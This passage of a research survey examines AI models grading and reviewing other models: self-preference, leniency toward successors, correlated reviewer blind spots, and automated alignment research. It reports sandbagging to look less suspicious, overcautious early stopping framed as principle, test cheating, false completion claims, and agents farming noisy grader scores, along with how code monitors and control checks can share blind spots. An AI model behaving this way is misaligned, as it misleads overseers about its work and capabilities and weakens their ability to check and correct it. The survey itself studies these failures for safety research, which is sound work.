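Anthropic acknowledges that the grader's biases may have affected the scores but doubts that they contributed much to Opus 4.8's strong results, citing its self-preference test. That test found no notable self-preference in Opus 4.8, but the grader was Opus 4.7, which showed favoritism of up to 0.4 points. That would be about 0.24 points on the constitution scale, which spans six points instead of ten. If the grader gave every Claude model a bonus of that size, it would not explain why Opus 4.8 did better than its predecessors, but it could inflate all their scores.

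An older model's grade of its successor is harder to interpret if the older model helped train the successor by ranking responses. Successful training would then lead to a high grade whether the successor has become better or has only learned the grader's preferences. Anthropic gives a related warning that a model may score well because it reasons about situations in the same way as its grader. A grade from people, or from a model that had no part in the training, would be more informative.

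Even where people check a model's verdicts, they may check for only one kind of mistake. Anthropic had Sonnet 4.6 read 1,000 transcripts from Mythos Preview's tests of dangerous capabilities and score them for signs of refusal or deliberate underperformance. A researcher then reviewed all 20 that scored above a low threshold and judged that in one of them Mythos Preview had deliberately submitted a worse answer to look less suspicious. This procedure can correct a grader that is too harsh but not one that is too lenient, because the researcher never sees transcripts wrongly scored below the threshold. The low threshold reduces this risk, and reading a random sample of the other 980 would have let the researcher estimate how many cases the grader missed.

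### Reviewing the safety report

Models have also reviewed what a developer says about a newer model. Before releasing Opus 4.8, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview a nearly final draft of the alignment assessment and access to many internal discussions. Anthropic asked it to check whether the draft misrepresented anything or left out important concerns, and to write a short opinion for publication. Mythos Preview could send other agents to look into particular points.

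Mythos Preview found the draft broadly accurate and reported no false statements, but suggested several improvements. The draft concluded that Opus 4.8's growing tendency to speculate about how a grader would score its work had not made its outward behavior worse. Mythos Preview pointed out that no evaluation had tested specifically for behavior aimed at gaming the training process. It also recommended more discussion of Opus 4.8's habit of stopping early and presenting this as a matter of principle. Anthropic agreed that it would ideally have better measurements of training-gaming.

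The reviewer did more than approve the document, but its task was to compare the report with what employees had said, not to determine independently whether Opus 4.8 was safe. This comparison would miss any concern that nobody at the company had raised. The case is also probably easier than many future ones will be, because Mythos Preview, though older, was more capable than Opus 4.8.

In an earlier attempt at the review, Mythos Preview found information about its review of the Opus 4.7 assessment and produced a very similar one instead of working from scratch. Anthropic then told it to avoid discussions of previous reviews. This differs from self-attribution bias because the earlier review concerned another model, but here too, seeing its own past judgment made the reviewer less independent.

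Anthropic has continued to use such reviews. Mythos 5 reviewed the findings on Opus 5, and Anthropic included a review by Claude in its September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. These reviews show that a model can find omissions in a report on a newer, related model, but not how many it misses or whether it would have found more in a report on an unrelated model.

Researchers have not yet directly measured whether models favor their successors. They could plant known flaws in safety reports and transcripts, tell some reviewer models that the material concerns their successor and others that the same material concerns another company's model, and count how many flaws each group finds. This would measure the effect of the label. To measure the effect of the successor's writing and reasoning, researchers would also need real transcripts from successors and unrelated models, matched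 for how serious their flaws are and how hard those flaws are to find.

### A rule against leniency

In Claude's constitution, Anthropic asks Claude to evaluate and monitor other models, including its own copies and successors, as instructed and without special leniency. Anthropic also tells Claude not to steer models it helps develop toward Claude's own views about training or toward preserving Claude's own traits.

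Anthropic's tests of how well Claude follows the constitution offer little evidence on this rule. The 15 scores cover broad areas such as ethics and safety, and narrower traits such as honesty and psychological security, but none specifically measures fairness toward other models. The self-preference test is more relevant, but it tests only the effect of the name on a transcript, and a model that ignores the name may still be lenient for other reasons.

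A rule can help when a model's leniency is deliberate. In the Bloom scenarios, Sonnet 4 declined to judge its own option after recognizing the conflict of interest, which is roughly the behavior such a rule should encourage. Self-attribution bias seems to work differently, since it appeared without any stated reason to favor the work. In Lehr and colleagues' experiments, telling models to be neutral barely reduced their preference for their own names.

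The rule also does not cover honest mistakes. For example, a copy of Claude might apply the same standard to every author but find an unsound argument convincing for the same reason its author did.

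## When models evaluate safety research

A mistake that a model shares with its copies matters more when they review evidence that the next model is safe. In automated alignment research, agents would also help decide whether a new model is safe to deploy, and people would read only part of the agents' work.

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), of the UK government's AI Security Institute, argue in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* that such a program could produce a convincing but badly wrong safety assessment even if no agent is trying to sabotage it. They set aside scheming, in which an agent covertly pursues a goal of its own.

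### From one generation to the next

In one plan for automated alignment research, many copies of Agent N work with human researchers on aligning its successor, Agent N+1. They then produce an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that Agent N+1 is not scheming. If the assessment is favorable enough, the developer deploys Agent N+1, which then helps to assess Agent N+2. The plan only works if the first agent isn't scheming. Agents also do more of the research in each later generation, so each assessment must establish that people will be able to judge the new agent's research, which the next assessment will rely on.

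Some of this research consists of crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem or writing the code for an experiment, which have clear standards of success that experts agree on. Fuzzy tasks lack such standards, though some are still easy to judge. For example, anyone can tell whether a picture contains a bus, even if they couldn't write down the rule. Bowkis and colleagues worry about fuzzy tasks on which human judgment is systematically flawed, because human approval is then a poor guide to whether the work is right.

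A safety assessment depends on at least two judgments. Nobody can safely give a powerful model the chance to cause a disaster to see what it does, so researchers study substitutes, such as honesty tests or models with deliberately planted flaws. Someone then has to judge what the results imply about the real model and how strong the combined evidence is. Even work that looks clear-cut requires judgment. For example, an agent that tests a model for bad behavior has to decide which behaviors to look for, how to build the test environment and how to read an ambiguous transcript.

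Individual results can be wrong without anyone noticing. Agents already cheat on hard tasks or misreport their results. Bowkis and colleagues quote developers' figures showing that, on impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. People can catch many such errors now, but training on human approval removes only the errors people notice. Agents may also make mistakes that a person wouldn't think to look for, such as naming a file "scheming_test.py" where the model under test can see it.

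In most sciences, later experiments expose such errors. Physicists gave up the aether, the medium that supposedly carried light, after experiments failed to support it. But an overoptimistic safety assessment might be exposed only by the behavior of a misaligned model already in use.

### Adding up the evidence

The assessment can also be wrong when every individual result is sound. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each suggest Agent N+1 isn't scheming, but that all rely on the same theory of how models behave. Suppose, for illustration, that scheming and not scheming are equally likely at first, and that each paper's reassuring result is twice as likely if the agent isn't scheming as if it is. If the papers are independent, the odds against scheming double ten times, to 1,024 to 1, and the chance of scheming falls to about 0.1%.

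Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the shared theory is wrong, and that a schemer would then produce reassuring results as often as an honest agent. Ten reassuring results from a schemer, relative to ten from an honest agent, now have a likelihood of

$$0.9\times\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{10}+0.1\approx 0.101$$

The chance of scheming is therefore 0.101/1.101, or about 9%. Ninety more papers based on the same theory would leave it at about 9%.

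Agents that share weights and training data are likely to share assumptions, and agents trained on the same reward model inherit its biases. Human reviewers also share biases, and research groups copy one another's methods. Some of these connections are easy to see, as when two papers use the same technique, but others aren't. They can also appear suddenly. If Agent N+1 learned to manipulate its own training, every result that had assumed it couldn't would fail at the same time. Relying on a few key papers makes the evidence easier to combine, but the assessment then depends on the agent that picked them.

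Human research has all these problems too. Bowkis and colleagues expect them to be worse with agents, which produce more papers and are more alike than human researchers. This is plausible, but they argue for it without measuring it.

### Where favoritism fits

Judges that share a blind spot can all miss the same flaw, even if none of them favors anyone. Suppose five reviewers each miss 20% of the flaws in safety research. If their misses are independent, all five miss a given flaw with probability $0.2^5$, or about 3 times in 10,000. But suppose 10% of flaws lie in a blind spot that all five share, and each reviewer misses about 11% of the rest, which keeps each one's overall miss rate at 20%. Then all five miss a flaw about 1 time in 10, or roughly 300 times as often. Testing the reviewers one at a time wouldn't reveal the difference, because each still catches 80% of flaws.

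A blind spot of this size gives any two reviewers' misses a correlation of 0.44, which is not extreme. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* found much higher correlations within single model families, though on other tasks.

Now suppose each reviewer also favors the author, and so lets through half of the flaws it notices. The last column adds a human reader who misses 40% of flaws, independently of the models.

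| Five model reviewers | All five pass the flaw | The human reader passes it too |
|---|---|---|
| Independent misses, no favor | 0.03% | 0.01% |
| Independent misses, with favor | 7.8% | 3.1% |
| Shared blind spot, no favor | 10.0% | 4.0% |
| Shared blind spot, with favor | 14.8% | 5.9% |

Even this much favoritism does slightly less damage than the blind spot, as long as the reviewers are lenient toward different papers. If all five are lenient toward the same papers, perhaps because they like the same writing style, they will together pass about half of all flawed papers even without a blind spot. Favoritism is therefore most dangerous to a safety assessment when the reviewers share it, because it then becomes another source of correlated error.

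An agent that compiles the overall assessment might also favor papers that use concepts it finds natural, by giving them more weight or choosing them as the key evidence.

The usual remedies for favoritism, such as hiding names or switching to another company's model, would not remove a blind spot that comes from training data the models share. In the example, one mediocre human reader is more useful than any number of additional models that share the blind spot. Other researchers have measured whether models' errors become more alike as the models improve.

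### What AI reviewers notice

There is little direct evidence on how well models review safety research, but researchers have tested AI reviewers on ordinary science. The AAAI-26 conference attached a clearly labeled AI review to each of the 22,977 main-track papers that reached full review. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp et al., 2026) describes the system, which checked each paper in stages, could run code to test the paper's mathematics, and critiqued its own draft review. Each paper cost less than $1 to review. The system gave no scores or recommendations and did not replace the human reviewers.

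In 5,834 survey responses, authors and committee members rated the AI reviews above the human ones on six of nine criteria. The biggest lead, 0.67 points on a scale from −2 to 2, was for finding technical errors. They rated the AI reviews worse on the other three criteria, which were dwelling on minor issues, making technical errors and giving unhelpful suggestions. Of the committee members, 47% agreed that the AI review had found something a human reviewer would have struggled to catch, and 49% agreed that it had missed something a human would probably have caught. The survey was voluntary, and respondents knew which reviews were AI-written.

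*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) compares individual criticisms from human and AI reviewers. Forty-five scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from Nature and its sister journals. The criticisms came from the papers' human reviewers and from agents based on GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro. The scientists rated 60% of GPT-5.2's criticisms as correct, significant and well supported, compared with 48% for the best human reviewer of each paper. GPT-5.2 was wrong more often than that reviewer, but its correct criticisms were more often significant. The agents could make at most five criticisms per paper, which probably raised the average quality of their criticisms.

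The same study shows why several AI reviewers may add less than their individual quality suggests. It paired each criticism with every criticism by another reviewer of the same paper. The two criticisms made the same point in 21% of pairs from two AI reviewers and 3% of pairs from two human reviewers. Part of this gap comes from length, since human reviews averaged 8.8 criticisms and AI reviews 4.2. By a rough calculation, two human reviewers shared two or three of their roughly nine points each, while two AI reviewers shared most of their roughly four.

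Much of this overlap may be sound criticism of obvious problems. But the three AI reviewers also left out many of the same points. Together they raised only 46% of the points that human reviewers had made. Of the AI reviewers' criticisms, 26% matched no human's, and experts judged 82% of those correct. Adding one AI reviewer to a human panel would help more than adding a second or third.

### Scores and decisions

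Scores matter more than comments when a developer wants a verdict. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026) studied 75,800 reviews from the machine learning conference ICLR 2026. A detector classed 21% of them as fully AI-generated. On the 8,015 papers with both human and AI reviews, average human scores predicted acceptance better than average AI scores. Given one accepted and one rejected paper, the human scores ranked the accepted one higher 82% of the time and the AI scores 71% of the time.

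The comparison favors the human scores in two ways. The people who made the decisions had read these reviews and may have discounted any that looked AI-written. Humans also wrote most of the reviews, so the human average usually included more reviews. Acceptance is also an imperfect measure of quality.

Baumann and colleagues also had agents built on GPT-5.1 and Claude review 60 of the papers. The agents' scores correlated at 0.49 with each other but only 0.15 with human scores. If the agents agreed only because their scores tracked the papers' true quality, these figures would imply that each agent's scores correlated at 0.7 with true quality and human scores at only about 0.2. It seems more likely that the agents also shared tastes or errors.

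When a model rewrote a paper after seeing the paper's first AI review, the AI scores rose by an average of 0.45 points, although nobody had done any new research. The rewritten papers also became more like one another. An agent whose research has to pass a model's review could learn to raise its scores by rewriting papers without improving the research.

Some results are more favorable to AI judges. *IdeaScientist* (2026) compared model scores with those of two experts on 50 research proposals. The experts' scores had a correlation of 0.56 with each other, and the three best judges' scores had correlations of 0.51 to 0.59 with the experts' average. An average is less noisy than a single expert's scores, so a third, similar expert should have a correlation of about 0.63 with it. The judges therefore did slightly worse than another expert would. Among the judges, self-preference was negligible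 in Qwen3.6-27B and larger in Claude-4.8, although Claude agreed slightly more with the other judges.

### Does favor for AI-written papers survive a control for quality?

Conference records seem at first to show favoritism. Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026), in *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*, used vocabulary to detect AI assistance in papers and reviews from three machine learning conferences. These are the average ratings at ICLR in 2024 and 2025:

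| | Review without detected AI help | Review with AI help | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper without detected AI help | 5.12 | 5.37 | +0.25 |
| Paper with AI help | 4.15 | 4.78 | +0.63 |

AI-assisted reviews gave higher scores than other reviews to every kind of paper, but the gap was 0.38 points larger for AI-assisted papers. Because the papers may have differed in quality, the researchers compared the two kinds of review on the same paper. Across the 10,945 papers that had both, the extra advantage for AI-assisted papers fell to about 0.10 points and just missed statistical significance.

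Sharma and colleagues attribute most of the original gap to leniency toward weak papers. On papers that a separate human reviewer had rated 3 or lower, AI-assisted reviews gave scores 0.4 to 0.5 points higher than human reviews did, regardless of who wrote the paper. AI-assisted papers made up 6.2% of this group but 2.2% of the best-rated papers, so a reviewer who is lenient toward weak papers will appear to favor AI-assisted ones.

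The control does not rule out favoritism entirely. When the researchers analyzed each quality level separately, one method still showed about half a point of extra leniency toward AI-assisted papers of middling quality. The stricter comparison within papers showed no significant effect at any level, but each level included only 29 to 173 AI-assisted papers. The remaining half point could also come from differences in quality, since a single human rating is a noisy measure of it.

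When GPT-4o reviewed papers alone, it rated nearly all of them between 6 and 7. People rated AI-assisted papers about a point lower than other papers, so a reviewer that gave every paper the same rating would seem to favor AI-assisted papers by about a point, even though it treated them no differently. Such a reviewer would still be dangerous in a safety assessment, because its approval would carry almost no information.

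AI help may also matter less than the records suggest. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized experiment at the ICML 2026 conference, where letting reviewers use models for limited assistance had almost no effect on scores or decisions. However, 22.5% of the reviewers who were not allowed to use a model admitted to using one, which would have made any real effect look smaller.

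These studies mostly concern people who used a model. *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II* (Liu, Krishnaraj and colleagues, 2026) reports a small experiment in which AI reviewers working alone did prefer proposals written entirely by AI. A human expert and three models each wrote a one-page plan for eight research projects. Four human reviewers gave the AI and human plans the same average score, 3.5 out of 5. Claude Opus 4.8 gave the AI plans 4.5 and the human plans 3.6, and ChatGPT Pro 5.5 gave them 4.4 and 3.5.

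Family preference does not explain this gap. Of the three models' plans, Claude Opus 4.8 scored Claude's lowest and ChatGPT's highest. ChatGPT Pro also scored ChatGPT's highest. The scoring rubric may be part of the cause, because it gave credit for naming tools and addressing risks. The AI plans tended to list tools exhaustively and include a routine step about risk. The AI reviewers may have accepted these at face value, while the human reviewers may have discounted them. The size of the gap is uncertain because there were only eight human plans and the human reviewers were among the paper's authors.

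A statement that AI did the work can instead lower a paper's ratings from AI reviewers. Leysen, Daniëls and colleagues (2026), in *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers*, had six AI reviewers rate versions of 150 ICLR 2027 submissions that differed only in the required statement about AI use. Statements that AI had helped with writing, code or research made no significant difference. Three reviewers gave significantly lower ratings when the statement said that an AI agent had planned and run the experiments. Gemini 4 Argon lowered its ratings by 0.48 points on a ten-point scale when it gave a rating without a written review. All six gave lower ratings when AI had supposedly done everything, by between 0.22 and 4.12 points depending on the reviewer and the format.

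The researchers tried only one wording for each level of AI use, so they can't tell which part of the statement caused the penalty. The result is still evidence against the idea that models generally favor one another. It also fits Chae and colleagues' test with research proposals, where a proposal's actual author made no significant difference to its score.

In automated alignment research, reviewers would usually know that agents had done the work. If they marked the work down for this, they would be stricter but no better at telling sound research from flawed research. But an agent that checks its own experiment in the same conversation may be too lenient, as Khullar and colleagues found with code.

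### When research adapts to its reviewers

A review system can also get worse because researchers adjust to it. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?*, model this as a game. Authors choose between exploratory research and work designed to be accepted, and reviewers choose between careful checking and cheap signs of merit, such as polish or a familiar structure. Let $x$ be the share of authors who aim at acceptance and $y$ the share of reviews that rely on cheap signs. With the illustrative numbers in the paper, the extra payoffs from these two choices are

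$$D_{\text{author}}=-0.1+0.4y,\qquad D_{\text{reviewer}}=-0.2+0.4x$$

Authors benefit from aiming for acceptance rather than exploring once more than a quarter of reviews are superficial. When more than half of authors aim for acceptance, they submit so many papers that careful checking takes too much work, and reviewers benefit from being superficial. If both shares start above these thresholds, they grow until nobody explores or checks carefully, but if both start below, exploration and careful review prevail.

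In the example, the acceptance rate is 65% under either outcome, so publication counts can't distinguish the two. But if work designed for acceptance has only 60% of the scientific value of exploratory work, the value of accepted work per submission falls from 0.65 to 0.39. Once the bad outcome takes hold, guaranteed careful audits of more than 75% of papers would reverse it. Smaller or temporary audit programs work only if they push the community back across the boundary between the two outcomes.

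The model's numbers are invented, and it does not predict what will happen at any real conference. It shows that the decline does not depend on favoritism, and the paper cites Sharma and colleagues' results for the same distinction. Favoritism could speed up the decline, because work written to please superficial reviewers has an even bigger advantage if they also prefer text that resembles their own. A developer would create similar incentives by rewarding research agents for work that models approve after a rushed review.

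### Research that a benchmark can score

Some alignment research does not need a reviewer's approval. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes a project of Anthropic's fellowship program in which agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for training methods to fix ten failures in small open models. The failures included deception, sycophancy and obeying harmful requests disguised by a jailbreak. Five agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. They proposed methods, trained the model for about 30 minutes at a time and saw one another's results.

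Three to five benchmarks measured each failure. The score on a benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

$$\text{closed}=\frac{\text{score}-\text{baseline}}{1-\text{baseline}}$$

A rise from 0.4 to 0.7 therefore counts as 0.5. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares, which is zero if the score on any benchmark doesn't improve, so they couldn't neglect one benchmark to do well on the others. The evaluation also disqualified methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

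The most important check was another benchmark that the agents never saw. The top method for each of the ten failures also beat the untrained model on this hidden test, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large. A persuasive report could not have earned these scores. Some benchmarks graded answers by a fixed rule, so a judge's preferences could not affect the scores. Others used a language model as the grader, so matching its preferences could still have raised scores if similar judges graded both the visible and the hidden tests.

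The researchers also prohibited the agents from training the small models on text from Claude or any other frontier model. Otherwise an agent could have trained a small model to answer like Claude, copying Claude's existing alignment and quirks instead of finding a new method. A monitor read the code for every method and rejected violations. The monitor was also Claude Opus 4.8, so it could have shared the agents' blind spots. The operating system kept the hidden test data out of the agents' reach, so the design did not rely on the monitor alone.

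Twenty-eight experienced researchers proposed ideas for seven of the failures, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. The agents took 6.4 hours on average to do this. Chen, Wen and Kirchner do not treat this as a direct comparison, because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' best method was chosen from about 150 attempts.

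Models' judgment had a larger role in two extensions. In one, the agents tried to improve the results of models with 32 and 72 billion parameters in Petri, an automated audit in which models simulate conversations and score the behavior they see. The agents were therefore optimizing for a model's judgment. In the other, agents could use only methods that a model judged novel. The winning methods scored 64 and 66 for novelty, against 36 and 41 for human ideas, but a model gave those scores.

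People had chosen the benchmarks, so they had already made the fuzzy judgment that these tests measure deception or sycophancy. The choice mattered because methods the agents developed on a single benchmark did not generalize. Bowkis and colleagues expect agents to propose their own measures eventually. A flaw in such a measure would affect all later research that uses it.

### Research that needs judgment

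How far this success extends depends on how much alignment research can be scored in a similar way. Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025) distinguishes three kinds of work by how people evaluate it. In "number-go-up" research, they check whether a clear measure improved, as in the benchmark experiment. In normal science, they ask whether an experiment was sound, whether a hypothesis fits the data, and what the hypothesis predicts. In conceptual research, as in philosophy or futurism, experiments and formal proofs can't settle the question, so people have to rely on thinking about it.

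Carlsmith considers much alignment research normal science and is optimistic about automating it, because people have a good record of evaluating such work. Their record with conceptual research is much weaker. But agents could do a great deal of experimental work on evaluation itself, for example by testing how a model's behavior carries over from tasks people can check to tasks they can't. The results could help people decide when to trust an agent's conceptual work.

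Bowkis and colleagues are less hopeful than Carlsmith because they find that experimental work also involves fuzzy judgments. Even if an honesty experiment is flawless as normal science, someone still has to decide what it implies about a more capable model in an untested situation. The disagreement is partly about how much of a safety assessment depends on such judgments. Carlsmith's optimism would apply to most of the assessment if a few decisive experiments could settle the matter. But if the assessment rests on hundreds of suggestive results, its conclusion depends mostly on judging how they fit together.

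Agents may try to exploit noise in a judge's scores, as logs from another automated run show. Several Claude agents had to gather evidence for a claim about the AI safety community and write a blog post, which a language model graded. The agents noticed that the grades were noisy, so they kept resubmitting the same text in the hope of a lucky grade. After about 150 submissions, the post had barely changed. If the noise follows a bell curve, the highest of 100 grades for the same text will be about 2.5 standard deviations too high on average, so the best score can keep rising even if the post doesn't improve.

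Automatic measures did not always prevent this. In a run that the supervising researcher thought had gone well, one agent submitted more than ten near-duplicates to exploit noise in a held-out score that it could see. Chen, Wen and Kirchner's agents could not have exploited noise in the hidden benchmark this way, because they never learned their scores on it. In the most successful run, the agents reached the maximum score almost immediately, then devised harder tests of their own and found a method that passed them.

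Bowkis and colleagues see two main options for research that no benchmark can score. Developers can train agents on related tasks that people can check, such as predicting the results of experiments, and hope that the skill carries over. Or they can break a hard judgment into easier ones, for instance by having two models debate a claim until a person needs to settle only one point. Existing versions of the second approach have no good way to combine answers that share an assumption, which is the problem in the ten-paper example.

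They also propose experiments to measure how serious the problem is. Agents could attempt research projects that people finished after the agents' training cutoff, so the right answers exist but the agents haven't seen them. Or one team could have an agent hide errors in a collection of papers, and another team could try to find them with the help of other agents. The errors that every reviewer missed would give a direct estimate of the shared blind spot. Repeating the test with the authors' names changed and the papers reworded would show how much of that blind spot was due to favoritism.

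## Whether the effect grows with capability

The fifth premise is that the problem worsens as models grow more capable and people check less. This depends on four quantities that can move in different directions: how often a judge wrongly prefers its own output, how firmly it sticks with its wrong answers, how similar different models' errors are, and how well people can find the errors that remain.

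### Fewer errors, each harder to dislodge

Suppose an older judge and a newer one each compare 100 of their own answers with a rival's.

| | Older judge | Newer judge |
|---|---|---|
| Questions on which its own answer is worse | 40 | 10 |
| Share of those on which it votes for itself | 50% | 85% |
| Undeserved votes | 20 | 8.5 |

The newer judge casts fewer than half as many undeserved votes, so its rankings are better. But when its own answer was worse, it recognized the better one in only 15% of cases, compared with half for the older judge. The number of undeserved votes is the number of worse answers a judge gives times the rate at which it votes for them. That rate can't exceed 100%, so it can at most double from the older judge's 50%. A model that cuts its worse answers by more than half must therefore cast fewer undeserved votes per question. It could still cast more in total if it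 judged more questions. With ten times as many, the newer judge would cast 85 undeserved votes to the older judge's 20.

Chen and colleagues found roughly this pattern on tasks with checkable answers. They had 11 open models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families judge their own answers against those of the same seven comparison models, and looked at questions where exactly one of the two answers was right. On math, when Qwen2.5-72B chose its own answer, that answer was right 96.6% of the time. But when its own answer was wrong, it still chose it 86% of the time on math and 73% on multiple choice. More accurate models tended to choose their own wrong answers more often on math and multiple choice, though the trend was less clear on programming.

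The 96.6% is weaker evidence of fairness than it sounds, because a judge that always chose Qwen's answer would have scored about 96% too. Qwen's two math figures together imply that its answer was the wrong one on only about 4% of these questions. The same problem affects the study's finding that models which solve more problems are better judges (correlations of 0.71 to 0.90). Every pair included the judge's own answer, so judges that always chose their own answers would have produced a similar correlation.

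The 86% figure depends heavily on which rival models are used. When Roytburg and colleagues reran the experiment, Qwen2.5-72B chose its own wrong math answers 41% of the time against GPT-4o but almost always against Mistral 7B, a much weaker model. It also chose other models' wrong answers over Mistral's right ones about 95% of the time, so it was mostly rejecting Mistral's answers rather than favoring its own. Chen and colleagues gave every rival equal weight in their average, so the few questions that a strong model gets wrong and a weak rival gets right have a large effect on the result.

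### Undeserved votes by model size

Roytburg and colleagues' control for hard questions shows the trend more accurately. This table shows how often Qwen2.5 judges voted for their own answer when it was the worse one and, in parentheses, how much more often they did so than they voted for another model's worse answer.

| Parameters | Following instructions | Multiple choice | Math | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
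| 0.5 billion | 49.8% (−0.2) | – | – | – |
| 1.5 billion | 48.7% (−0.4) | – | – | – |
| 3 billion | 41.4% (−2.3) | 53.9% (+2.8) | 48.1% (−1.5) | 50.1% (−0.4) |
| 7 billion | 37.6% (+4.9) | 52.8% (+10.3) | 49.7% (+9.4) | 45.0% (+6.6) |
| 14 billion | 24.9% (+9.2) | 60.0% (+12.9) | 35.7% (−2.8) | 25.8% (+6.9) |
| 32 billion | 22.3% (+11.9) | 67.6% (+17.1) | 49.1% (+12.4) | 15.3% (+0.5) |
| 72 billion | – | 62.0% (+19.3) | 54.1% (+20.0) | 25.8% (+10.3) |

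On instruction-following, larger judges voted for their own worse answers less often, but more of those votes depended on who had written the answer. (The 7-billion-parameter figure pools five rivals; against the one rival that the other sizes faced, the surplus was 3.3 points.) The surplus also rose steadily on multiple choice. It varied erratically on math and programming, where the larger models had few wrong answers to test (only 20 in math for the largest). Llama and Gemma judges followed the same general pattern. In all three families, the largest models had a higher surplus than the smallest on all three tasks with checkable answers, although Llama's surplus on math was below zero at every size.

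The multiple-choice results are a real version of the example above. The 3-billion-parameter judge had 173 worse answers and the 72-billion one had 50, so undeserved votes fell from about 93 to 31. The surplus votes among them, which are the part that comes from self-preference, rose from about 5 to about 10. Nearly all of that increase came between 3 and 7 billion parameters, and from 7 billion up the number stayed between 9 and 11.

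Roytburg and colleagues report that their control lowers measured bias regardless of model size, but it removed a smaller share of the bias in larger models. On multiple choice, it removed 95% of the smallest Qwen judge's undeserved vote and 69% of the largest one's. The result is therefore compatible with growth, and the researchers say that the trend toward more self-preference in larger models persists. Part of that trend may have a cause other than self-preference. A large model may argue for a wrong answer more convincingly than the models that supplied the comparison answers, and any judge might then prefer its version.

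### Comparing answers of equal quality

Yang and colleagues tried to remove differences in quality. They had 20 models answer 100 everyday requests, such as how to clean a showerhead. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored each answer from 0 to 10 on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, and the researchers averaged the scores. Two answers to the same request counted as equal in quality if their averages differed by no more than 0.25. Each judge then compared its own answers with others of equal quality, seeing each pair in both orders. A vote for itself counted only if it chose its own answer both times.

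Many judges change their verdict when the answers swap places, so even a fair judge would choose its own answer twice in fewer than half of the pairs. To find the right point of comparison, the researchers had each judge compare equally good answers from two other models, with one of them designated as the target. This self-excluded baseline is the rate at which the judge chose the target both times. Each pair counts twice, once with each answer as the target, so the baseline is simply half the share $c$ of pairs on which the judge is consistent:

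$$\text{Bias}=P(\text{chooses its own answer twice})-\frac{c}{2}$$

Meituan's LongCat-Flash-Chat and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had similar baselines, 43.4% and 42.2%. LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer 74.1% of the time, a bias of 30.7 points, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so only 19.3% of the time, a bias of −22.9 points.

Subtracting the baseline can't remove a judge's preference for its own style, although Yang and colleagues believe it does. That preference favors the judge's answers in the main test but cancels out in the baseline, where the target is no more likely than its opponent to share the judge's style.

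Yang and colleagues measured capability by asking each judge to pick the better of two answers whose scores differed by at least 2.5 points. Thirteen of the 20 models were right at least 80% of the time. Six of these favored themselves by more than 8 points, four disfavored themselves by more than 8, and three fell in between. The researchers conclude that capability is often uncorrelated, or even negatively correlated, with low bias. Based on the published figures, the correlation between the 13 judges' accuracy and their bias is only about 0.15, which is no evidence of a trend in either direction.

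However, this test had little chance of detecting a trend. The 13 judges, each tested on 100 pairs, all had accuracies between 81% and 87%, a range that chance alone could produce. Comparisons within model families are also inconclusive. DeepSeek-V3.2 was far more biased than the earlier DeepSeek-V3 (22.6 points versus 2.4), while the larger of two Gemma 3 models was slightly less biased than the smaller one.

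The main weakness is that two language models decided which answers were equally good. Their scores for the same answer differed by 0.54 points on average, about twice the gap that counted as equal, so many pairs must have been unequal. This could make strong judges look biased. When a strong model's answer scores too low by chance, the method pairs it with a worse answer, and the judge's correct vote for its own answer looks like bias. The two scorers may also share preferences that a judge lacks. Sonnet 4.5 may underrate its own answers, or GPT-5 and Gemini may overrate them. In a check on deliberately difficult cases, three human experts agreed with the scores 79.8% of the time about whether two answers were equal.

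### Newer models

Ansari and colleagues tested two current models from each of four companies, so their medical experiment allows a rough comparison by capability. On questions from physicians, the higher-tier model favored itself more in three of the four families:

| Family | Higher-tier model | Bias in rank positions | Lower-tier model | Bias in rank positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.94 | GPT-5.6 Terra | 2.22 |
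| Claude | Opus 5 | 0.97 | Sonnet 5 | 0.65 |
| Qwen | 3.5 122B | 0.73 | 3.8 27B | 0.32 |
| Gemini | 3.1 Pro | 0.68 | 3.7 Flash | 1.24 |

Gemini may not be a real exception, because the eight judges together ranked the newer Flash model's answers above Pro's. But they also ranked Terra's answers above Sol's, which would make that family the exception instead. Whether we compare models by tier or by answer quality, the stronger model was more biased in three of the four families, which would happen about 31% of the time if capability made no difference.

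The researchers also had the models act as doctors in 200 simulated consultations and then rank the transcripts. The average bias was about half as large, between 0.53 and 0.62 positions depending on how much of the conversation the judges saw. The higher-tier model was again more biased, this time in all four families, although the two Gemini models were nearly tied. On the physicians' questions, bias depended more on the developer than on the tier, since both GPT models were more biased than any of the other six.

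Other recent tests found little self-favoring bias. Chae and colleagues found no reliable self-preference among ten recent models in their blind test. *CAREBench* (2026), a benchmark for risks to children that uses frontier models as graders, found no strong tendency for graders to be lenient toward their own model families. In Anthropic's tests with labeled transcripts, Claude Opus 4.7 slightly favored transcripts attributed to Claude, and Opus 4.8 did not. These results show that a capable model need not have a large bias, but none of them isolates the effect of capability.

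### Whether models' errors are becoming more alike

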